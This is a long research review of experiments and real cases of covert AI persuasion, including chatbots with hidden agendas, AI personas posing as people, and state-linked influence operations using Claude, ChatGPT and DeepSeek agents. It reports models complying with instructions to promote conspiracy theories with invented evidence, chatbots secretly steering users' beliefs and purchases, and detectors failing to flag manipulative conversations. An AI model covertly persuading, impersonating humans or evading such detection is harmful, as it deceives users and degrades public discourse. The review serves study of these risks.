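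Newer models varied widely when told to promote the theories and allowed to make up evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. An operator can choose whichever model complies.

More reassuringly, after the misleading conversations with the unguarded GPT-4o, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. Debunking also reduced the share of people who said they would post in support of the theory on social media by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by at most 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. People who found a theory more plausible were apparently still reluctant to support it publicly.

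### Does it matter whether people think they are talking to a human?

According to AIhub, the researchers in the experiments on elections and British policy told everyone they were talking to an AI, so those experiments don't show whether hiding the AI would change its effect. A few other teams have kept the message the same and changed only what people believed about its source.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points. Messages with the AI label raised support by about 1 point less than those with the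 human label (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more), and their effect was indistinguishable from that of unlabelled messages. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the lack of a clear difference.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people with conspiracy theories or other poorly supported beliefs that they would be talking either to an AI or to an "expert", but all of them talked to GPT-4o. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Not everyone who had been promised an expert believed they had talked to a person. In that group, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the suspicious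 participants didn't change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a more convincing disguise and found a different result. Its participants believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and had agreed beforehand to take part in studies that might deceive them. The researchers told some of them that they would debate an AI. They told the others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the software added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies to both groups from the same instructions. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by 13 among those who thought their partner was a person.

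This is the strongest evidence that concealing the AI can help, but the researchers removed 87 people who saw through the human disguise, leaving about 180 in the human condition. The AI condition had no matching group to remove. If the 87 had reacted like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would lower the 13-point drop to about 11. If they hadn't changed their views at all, the drop would be about 9, and concealment would lose most of its advantage. An operator can't discard suspicious readers, so these lower figures are more relevant to a real campaign.

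Ballot's and Boissin's results may differ because the experiments covered different subjects. People are warier of machines on questions of health, and Ballot's participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. Another possible reason, which Ballot and colleagues think likely, is that attitudes to AI worsened between the experiments. Boissin and colleagues also mention a working paper by Goel and others in which corrections were more persuasive when people thought they came from a human expert. Taken together, this evidence suggests that an AI label reduces the effect of a factual argument little or not at all on an unfamiliar policy, and perhaps by several points on a subject that matters to people personally.

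All these experiments used arguments based on evidence. The Zurich personas also cited invented experience, and such arguments depend on who is speaking. "As a nurse, I've seen this happen" stops being persuasive once the reader knows there is no nurse. Gallegos and colleagues expect an AI label to weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more than evidence-based ones, though they didn't test the personal kind.

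It isn't clear that such appeals work well. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) scored persuaders' messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority, using 32 conversations with GPT-5 from their own study and 750 debates from a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others. In both sets, people moved less when the messages relied more on authority, a category that included lines such as "an ER doctor told me". But the researchers didn't assign these styles at random, so persuaders may have turned to authority when they were losing.

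Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them appears to reduce its influence more reliably than telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that argued for a British policy. Only the notice on the survey page varied. One version followed the European Union's design for labelling AI content. Another disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade, which made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also gave people some protection.

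This fits how people normally treat advice. A shopper has little reason to distrust a recommendation just because it came from software, but does have reason to if the software earns a commission. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on which fact a campaign has been hiding. Readers of r/ChangeMyView already knew that commenters were trying to persuade them, so announcing that aim would have told them nothing new. A chatbot that users take for a neutral assistant could lose far more influence from the same announcement.

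### Before the conversation starts

All these experiments measure the effect of a conversation once it is under way. Participants had signed up, were usually paid, and answered an argument because the task required it, so the researchers did not have to win their attention, which is the hardest problem a campaign faces.

Suppose 1,000 people see a persona's comment, and 20 of them get drawn into a long exchange and move by 10 points. If the others scroll past, the group's average opinion moves by 0.2 points. In practice, some of the others would read the comment, and a single written message moved readers by about 7 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But those people read it as part of a survey. The same researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions in ordinary life, and Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, in which the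 subject had to come up on its own, found a far smaller effect.

Even willing participants differ in how much they respond. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message and found that about half barely changed their views. The rest shifted a lot early on, then moved part of the way back. An average shift of 10 points may therefore describe hardly anyone, and a campaign would mainly influence the half who could be persuaded, without knowing in advance who they were.

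The experiments also take place in private, one-to-one chats, so they can't capture how other people or personas on a forum might affect persuasion. People on a forum can point out a false claim or accuse the speaker of being a bot. A good reply can undo a lot of persuasion, as when a correction reversed the effect of Costello and colleagues' misleading conversations. Other personas could also join in on the same side, which might make a weak argument look popular.

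The labelling experiments also don't show how many people would leave on seeing an AI label, before reading or hearing the argument. They measure only how far an argument moves people who have already agreed to read it or talk to its author, whatever the label. r/ChangeMyView bans AI-generated comments, so users there would rarely get to make that choice. Concealment may have made each argument little more persuasive, but the personas couldn't have taken part without it.

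## Does hidden persuasion work in ordinary use?

To change someone's mind, a message must be received and then accepted, a distinction the political scientist John Zaller made in 1992. Researchers who pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot guarantee that the message is received, so they measure only whether it is accepted. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such studies may greatly overstate the threat to democracies, because real campaigns spend heavily just to get voters' attention.

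Hidden persuaders have more trouble delivering their message than open ones. Canvassers can raise their subject as soon as the door opens, but a chatbot with a secret agenda has to wait until the subject fits the conversation, and it risks revealing its aim if it mentions the subject too often or argues too hard. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which tested hidden and open persuasion on the same population.

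### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a custom-built chatbot that could search the web, read files and talk aloud. After four weeks, long enough for people to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people used a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, while the other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of those two groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

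The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. Someone who asked how to budget after losing a job, for example, might get ordinary advice followed by a remark that regular payments from the state are one idea for such situations. The researchers chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people, since many Americans have no firm view of it and it is relevant to everyday questions about money and work. They also paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations.

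These eight weeks of hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the 0.36 SD from one open conversation. On the five-point answer scale, the effects were 0.05 and 0.49 points. The 95% confidence interval for the hidden persuasion runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The researchers call the effect statistically significant based on a preregistered one-sided test, but it is close to the smallest effect they could detect. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

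### Few openings, and weak arguments when they came

People in the secretly persuaded group had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. Only 60% of the group ever encountered the subject. After five weeks only about a third had, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

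The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

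The obvious explanation for the small effect is that the message rarely arrived. To check this, the researchers estimated the effect on people who did receive it. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is less than 60% because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side. If the instructions influenced people only through those conversations, then the whole average effect must come from about half the group:

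0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

Rarity alone would put this figure close to 0.36, but it is only about a fifth of that, and even the top of its confidence interval, 0.136, is well under half. Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two in a tenfold gap, and most of the rest must come from what happened after the message arrived.

| Group | Estimated effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Everyone whose chatbot had the secret instructions | 0.034 |
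| People it argued with at least once | 0.068 |
| The same, among people whose conversations offered an opening in the day before the final survey | 0.14 |
| People who had one open conversation | 0.36 |

The timing of the survey explains some of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who discussed money or work on the day of that survey, which gave the AI a recent opening for a hidden argument, the estimated effect rises to about two-fifths of that of open persuasion. But these people may differ from the others in ways that affect the result, so this estimate is less reliable than the main one.

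The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Both models were capable of more, since they moved opinions by over half an SD in a separate test with a single open conversation. The researchers also used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third heard an average of 1.87 arguments and the bottom third 0.78, but opinions in the top third didn't move any further than those in the bottom third.

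A pilot experiment suggests that hidden persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. Before the main study, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. With some participants, the chatbot followed secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. It gave the others a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after about nine weeks the researchers could no longer detect it. The initial effect was five times that of the hints about basic income, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the pilot used a different subject and a different comparison group.

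### Users noticed

People who used the secretly slanted chatbot were more likely than those who used the ordinary one to say it was biased and trying to persuade them. The differences were small, at 0.12 and 0.13 SD, but more than three times as large as the change in attitudes. They were also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

They did not use it less during the experiment, and they trusted it about as much as other people did. But the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week, so their behaviour is a poor guide to whether ordinary customers would have left. A company that tried this would still have reason to worry. Velez and colleagues argue that a chatbot would have to raise politics more often or push harder to have a larger effect, and that either change would make the persuasion easier to detect.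 People were far more likely to say the chatbot in the open conversation was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 SD compared with a chat about autumn, which shows how steep this trade-off could be.

### When the user asks for advice

An AI with a hidden agenda can pursue it from the start of a conversation if the agenda concerns what the user is asking about. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on an everyday problem, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges. Those asking about loneliness, for example, rated the claim that AI can provide emotional support.

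The experiment had six conditions. In two, the assistant had a harmful hidden incentive, such as selling something or making the user dependent on it. In another two, its hidden incentive was to promote the user's wellbeing, and in the last two it had no hidden incentive. In each pair, one assistant used a personal profile of the user and the other did not.

Participants' ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction, but the median change was near zero. The direction of the changes is better evidence of the hidden incentives' effect. People whose assistant had a harmful incentive had about twice the comparison group's odds of moving towards the harmful belief. For instance, if 30% of the comparison group had moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%. However, some of the comparison group probably had an assistant steering them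 the other way, so the result may overstate the difference between a harmful assistant and a neutral one. The researchers measured beliefs only once after the conversation, so they can't tell whether the changes lasted.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing software for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed beliefs most. Only one of nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). A calm, reasonable conversation might change someone's mind more than one full of flattery. The audits that Velez and colleagues recommend, in which outsiders would ask a chatbot the same questions over time, might still detect a new slant, but they would not show how many people it had influenced.

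Chatbots can influence people even more easily when they are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When a search engine listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose one, 61.2% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide this aim, the figure fell to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of those users reported noticing any bias. Hiding the aim halved the chatbot's advantage over chance, from about 41 percentage points to 21, but the effect was still large.

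People probably don't care much which of several unread books they get, so they are easier to steer on that choice than on a political question. The effects also vary among more serious subjects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), models explicitly told to manipulate people nearly quintupled the odds that a person's belief would strengthen on financial questions, but had no clear effect on those odds for health questions.

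Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot in the book experiment also relied heavily on describing the other books flatly or adding warnings about them. These tactics predicted its success better than its praise for the sponsored books. A writing assistant can steer people in a similar way. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas the assistant had selected.

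### What changes when the speaker pretends to be human

Velez and colleagues hid the chatbot's aim, but everyone knew it was a chatbot. Participants had also been told at the start, weeks before the conversation, that they might encounter persuasive information. The general warning that protected people in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* came just before the conversation. The early notice is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because people in the open conversation had received it too and still moved by 0.36 SD.

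If pretending to be human made an argument much more persuasive, the results would be a poor guide to the effect of AI accounts posing as people on a forum. Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It told some participants it was an AI and others it was a human. The difference in effect was 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.018 points five weeks later, too small to distinguish from zero. On this subject at least, posing as a human gave the chatbot no clear advantage once the conversation had begun.

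A false identity can get a campaign onto a forum, and it also lets the campaign argue openly there. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment was limited to passing remarks because a long argument for or against basic income would have made users suspicious. A persona on a debating forum can spend a whole comment making its case because users expect people there to have opinions. The trade-off between arguing forcefully and staying hidden therefore applies mainly to campaigns that hide their aim, and much less to those that hide only who is speaking.

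This also helps explain why the Zurich personas earned deltas on 9% to 18% of the analysed comments while eight weeks of hidden persuasion had almost no effect. People on r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments, so the Reddit experiment was much closer to the open conversation about basic income than to the eight weeks of hints. Users also award deltas for partial changes of mind, while the 0.034 SD effect is an average over everyone, including the 40% who never encountered the subject.

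A high success rate on such a forum may have little effect on public opinion. Suppose one adult in a hundred posts an opinion and asks strangers to challenge it, and hidden personas get 15% of them to concede. That would be 1.5 adults in every thousand, not counting people who only read the discussion. To influence many more, a campaign would have to reach people who haven't asked to have their opinions challenged.

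The 2026 midterms suggest how hard that is. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of campaigns that used language models to hold text conversations with voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign that reported replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, with 10–20% of those who replied staying in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. A message from an invented neighbour might get more replies than these campaign texts did.

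Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising in the midterms but did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election, and a polling error of about four points could easily hide a one-point effect from AI. Such an effect could still decide a close race. The low response to the texts is more informative. It fits Simon's view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

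On social media, a persona can reach people uninvited by replying to their posts. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 machine-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement with tweets that had at least ten views fell by over 20%, but this doesn't show that anyone thought better of refugees. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested in a larger experiment on X whether replies tailored to hateful posts would make the posters reconsider, and concluded that such replies may make matters worse.

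## Who runs hidden persona campaigns, and what have they achieved?

Governments, state media, advertising firms and political supporters have all run campaigns with hidden AI personas. Most of the campaigns exposed in 2026 seem to have reached few people. The companies that exposed them measured how far the messages spread, but not whether they changed anyone's mind. A campaign can also run hundreds of personas that all seem to agree, whereas most experiments test a single persuader.

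### What a crowd adds to an argument

Seeing what other people think can change someone's mind, even if none of them makes a good argument. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms could exploit this by faking a crowd. Personas with different names and backgrounds would join several communities and take the same side in each. Readers would mistake them for independent people, conclude that most of their peers hold that view, and move towards it themselves.

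Suppose 30 residents are discussing a proposed bypass on a town forum, 15 for it and 15 against. An operator adds 30 personas, all against. Readers now see 45 of 60 people opposed, or 75%, though no resident has changed their mind. Some supporters may then think they are a small minority and stop posting, which makes the opposition look even larger.

The personas also spoil a normally sensible way of judging a question, which is to see whether people who looked into it separately came to the same answer. Suppose each resident has a 60% chance of being right about whether the bypass would reduce traffic, and a reader has no idea either way. If five residents independently conclude that it wouldn't, the odds that they are right are

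(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1,

or about 88%. If one operator wrote all five posts and would have written them whatever the facts, they are no evidence at all, and the reader should stay at 50%. A reader who can't tell these cases apart will be far too confident.

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to be harder to detect than older bots, because the personas can write differently from one another and post at different times. They also expect swarms to stay active for long periods, test many versions of a message and keep the most successful. But they acknowledge that swarms can't improve without measurable feedback, and platforms mostly supply likes, replies and shares. A swarm that learns from those will get better at attracting attention, which may not make it better at changing minds.

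The paper is mainly a forecast. One-to-one experiments can't show how much a second or a twentieth speaker would add to a claim's credibility. Extra personas might make the claim much more believable, or readers might stop paying attention after the first few.

Some of the harms Schroeder and colleagues describe don't depend on persuasion. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist until she stops writing. People who learn that many accounts are fake may also start dismissing real opponents as bots, so some operators might even welcome exposure.

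### IntelEye and the campaigns that agents ran

In September 2026, The New York Times published an investigation into campaigns that used AI agents, programs that can operate other software and complete tasks without a person prompting each step. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT*, US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. The Iranian network posed as American citizens, according to the Israeli news report *צבא הבוטים החדש* (Walla, 2026).

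US officials told the Times that this was one of the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had reported a similar change in August, writing that malicious operators had built AI into automated systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement. It called this a "technically significant development".

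Former employees of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, founded one of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, in Tel Aviv. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave agents control of them, though only about 1,000 were operational. The agents ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify. They commented on posts to boost engagement. The investigation found that they published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as Israel's elections approached.

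Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign and describes it as "defensive research and testing", meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection. If that is true, the accounts were LLM-driven personas but not part of a covert influence campaign as defined at the start, because nobody was trying to change what people believed.

Posting on both sides fits Sellek's explanation, since a firm working for Netanyahu would have little reason to attack him. But it would also fit a firm demonstrating its system to potential clients or trying to stir up argument. Calling the work defensive doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that was presented as a tool against disinformation while its owners sold it as a way to influence Malaysian elections. Sellek's quoted statement doesn't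 mention a test plan written before the accounts went live or a warning to the social media companies, either of which would make IntelEye's explanation more convincing.

Whatever the purpose, IntelEye put the accounts into a real election debate. Like the users of r/ChangeMyView, the people who read the accounts' comments had no chance to refuse.

Sellek also said that the agents weren't very successful. He has a reason to play down their influence, but by his figures, nine in ten of the accounts IntelEye bought didn't work, which suggests that automation hadn't solved even basic problems. Counts of the views and replies that the working accounts received would be better evidence than his account of their success.

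### Nine campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale, which OpenAI also uses. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a Category 1 campaign stays within one community or platform, while a Category 6 campaign leads to a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. The table lists who Anthropic says was responsible.

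| Operator | Main work given to Claude | Scale | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marketer in Kenya | Political posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Invented news and slanted rewrites of real articles | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Software for targeting Malaysian voters and running fake accounts | About 1,000 X accounts | 2 |
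| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling people in Iran and producing propaganda | More than 500 channels searched for information about people | 2 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news in favour of the Awami League, a party now out of power | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 |
| People working for three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, personas and propaganda in several languages | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | 3 |
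| A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, target lists and testimony for the United Nations | About 300 social media accounts | 3 |
| A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily radio broadcasts | 4 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Four Claude accounts supplying several outlets | None given |

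The operations most like an AI swarm did not spread furthest. The Malaysian campaign had about 1,000 accounts and data on millions of voters, but Anthropic found no sign that it had spread into real communities. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little visible response. The Central African operation had a radio station, which could reach listeners without fake accounts.

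Anthropic says it stopped the French agency's network before it could build a real audience, but that explains only part of the failure, because the network probably had at least four months to attract readers. The agency created most of the network's commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards.

Most of these operators used the model to do more of what they already did. The French agency had it rewrite the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and the Kenyan marketer used the same method to promote both politicians and shops. The operator in the Central African Republic also used Claude to manage its staff. Claude wrote contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles and recommended whom to dismiss.

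By impersonating the activist, the operators could use trust he had already earned, which an invented persona would have had to build. They had an AI agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also sent an invented news story to more than 30 contacts at once.

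Thirty people is a very small audience, but they had more reason to believe the message than strangers on X would. Some also faced more serious risks than being misled. The operation compiled files on people inside Iran that included their political views and arrest histories.

The ratings are rough, and a difference of one category is weak evidence of how many people saw a campaign. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because videos matching its output appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. It put the Malaysian network in Category 2 for a similar reason: the network used several platforms without spreading into real communities.

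View counts can be even less reliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed millions of views and likes for a senior official's account, which Anthropic couldn't verify. The platform also let its users choose how many artificial views a politician should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. An operator could show a client these artificial views as proof of success, even though they don't represent any additional readers.

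### Campaigns that borrowed an audience

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped influence operations produce more text and better translations but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. Several operations exposed in 2026 dealt with that problem by using someone else's audience.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes a hidden persona campaign it calls Bogus Bylines. The operators, who appeared to be in Iran, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.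 The operators also generated social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

The comparison is useful because the same people used the same model for both jobs. They got further by persuading a few editors than by commenting in bulk. That doesn't mean 2 million people read the articles, since most followers of a page never see any particular post. Not every article needed an editor's approval, either. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that one invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff don't review posts before they appear. But the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

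Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this would have been much harder for a similar Iranian operation a few years ago, because its English would have sounded less authentic. AI seems to have helped the operators do something they might not have managed without it.

OpenAI calls the other operation Dark Clark. Its Russian operators ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented person named Mia Clark. OpenAI believes the local people they hired didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published appears to have been original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and only sometimes to create campaign material such as fake leaked documents.

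In the campaign's best-known success, the operators claimed that they sent a fake email in May 2026, posing as a regional education authority in Peru, and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported on one event, and a Polish outlet then picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing to bar Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

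OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5, and it was the first at that level that the company had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). None of the first five operations OpenAI exposed, in 2024, scored above 2. But the rise from 2 to 5 isn't good evidence that AI has made hidden personas more influential. The Peruvian hoax depended on schools that trusted an official-looking email and on an old dispute between Poles and Ukrainians, and the operators could have carried it out without a language model.

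The same Russian organisation may be behind both this operation and the Central African one. Anthropic linked the Central African operator to Politology, which grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work, and Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found signs of a connection between Politology and Dark Clark. If Anthropic and OpenAI are both right, one organisation used their competing AI products on two continents, and each company could see only part of its work.

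Another Russian operation used the International Burke Institute, the fake expert community described earlier. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it. Meta said the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real research-hosting sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

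Typical posts promoting the institute got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3. Jessica Brandt, the former US intelligence official who wrote the Council's article, thinks the infrastructure matters more than the modest reach. A website with a long publication record may look more credible to someone who finds it during a future crisis. That possibility is a reason to keep watching the operation, but it doesn't show that the operation has influenced anyone.

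The Chinese campaign that used invented immigrants took a simpler approach, using its personas to encourage an influencer who was already publishing criticism of the United States (OpenAI, *June 2026 Threat Report*, 2026). OpenAI said the tactic appeared to be new. A few admiring comments might affect what such a person talks about next, and the influencer would then deliver the message to a real audience.

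### What the exposed campaigns can't show

These cases are a biased sample of hidden campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic can investigate people who use their services, but they can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek. The agent-run campaigns in the Times investigation used downloaded models, so the most automated operations may be the ones that AI companies are least likely to find. Careful operators are also harder to catch.

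If successful campaigns are harder to detect, the success rate among exposed campaigns could be far below the true rate. Suppose that 90 of 100 campaigns reach almost nobody and 10 reach a large audience. If investigators catch half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes, they will expose 45 failures and one success. Only about 2% of the exposed campaigns will have reached a large audience, compared with 10% of all campaigns.

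The published cases could also overstate how far hidden campaigns usually reach, because a campaign that reaches millions gives journalists, platforms and rival governments more chances to notice it. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found. The many attempts it left out may have achieved even less. Without knowing which bias is stronger, nobody can use the published cases to estimate how often hidden campaigns reach a large audience.

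Estimates for a single campaign can be wrong too. OpenAI originally put the Stop News operation in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent investigators later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. Dark Clark's operators likewise took credit for events they hadn't caused.

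Such exaggeration may help explain why campaigns continue despite poor results. An operator needs to show activity to a distant superior or a paying client, and AI makes activity easy to produce. The superior may be no better able than an outside researcher to tell whether the activity had any effect.

Even an accurate count of readers would not measure what they came to believe. Stop News had about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, yet OpenAI found no sign that people shared the videos or that the media cited them. Some viewers might have changed their minds without reacting publicly, while others might have watched for only a few seconds or disagreed. The Peruvian hoax did draw a response from a politician, but this doesn't show that people in Peru or Poland thought any worse of Ukraine afterwards.

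Likes and replies are an especially poor measure of whether a campaign has created a false impression of consensus. Someone could scroll through the bypass discussion without clicking on anything and conclude that most residents oppose the road, because even a comment with no likes adds to the apparent number of opponents. Low engagement is therefore weaker evidence of failure for a fake crowd than for a single persuader, although a crowd that hardly anyone sees can't influence many people.

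In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) similarly writes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. The cases from 2026 strongly support the point about quantity and quality. One person in Bangladesh could produce hundreds of false stories, and Iranian operators could write well enough for foreign editors to publish their work.

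The research that found no measurable effect from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign is still more direct evidence about what these campaigns achieve than any of these cases. To test a 2026 campaign in the same way, researchers would need to know who saw its posts and what those people believed before and after. An AI company usually knows neither, because it can't see what happens to an operation once the content leaves its service, as Anthropic acknowledges.

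## What is wrong with hidden persuasion if the argument is sound?

A good argument from a hidden persona may leave readers better informed, so an objection to the persona can't always rest on a false conclusion. People also object to other kinds of manipulation even when it is for their own good, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the main definitions differ on whether it includes an AI arguing honestly while hiding what it is.

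### One argument from three speakers

Suppose someone writes on a debating forum that all teachers should earn the same. A reply argues that physics graduates can earn much more outside teaching, that schools with equal pay therefore struggle to fill physics posts, and that higher pay for physics teachers would fill some of those posts. Assume the argument is sound. A language model wrote the reply for an operator who wants physics teachers to earn more.

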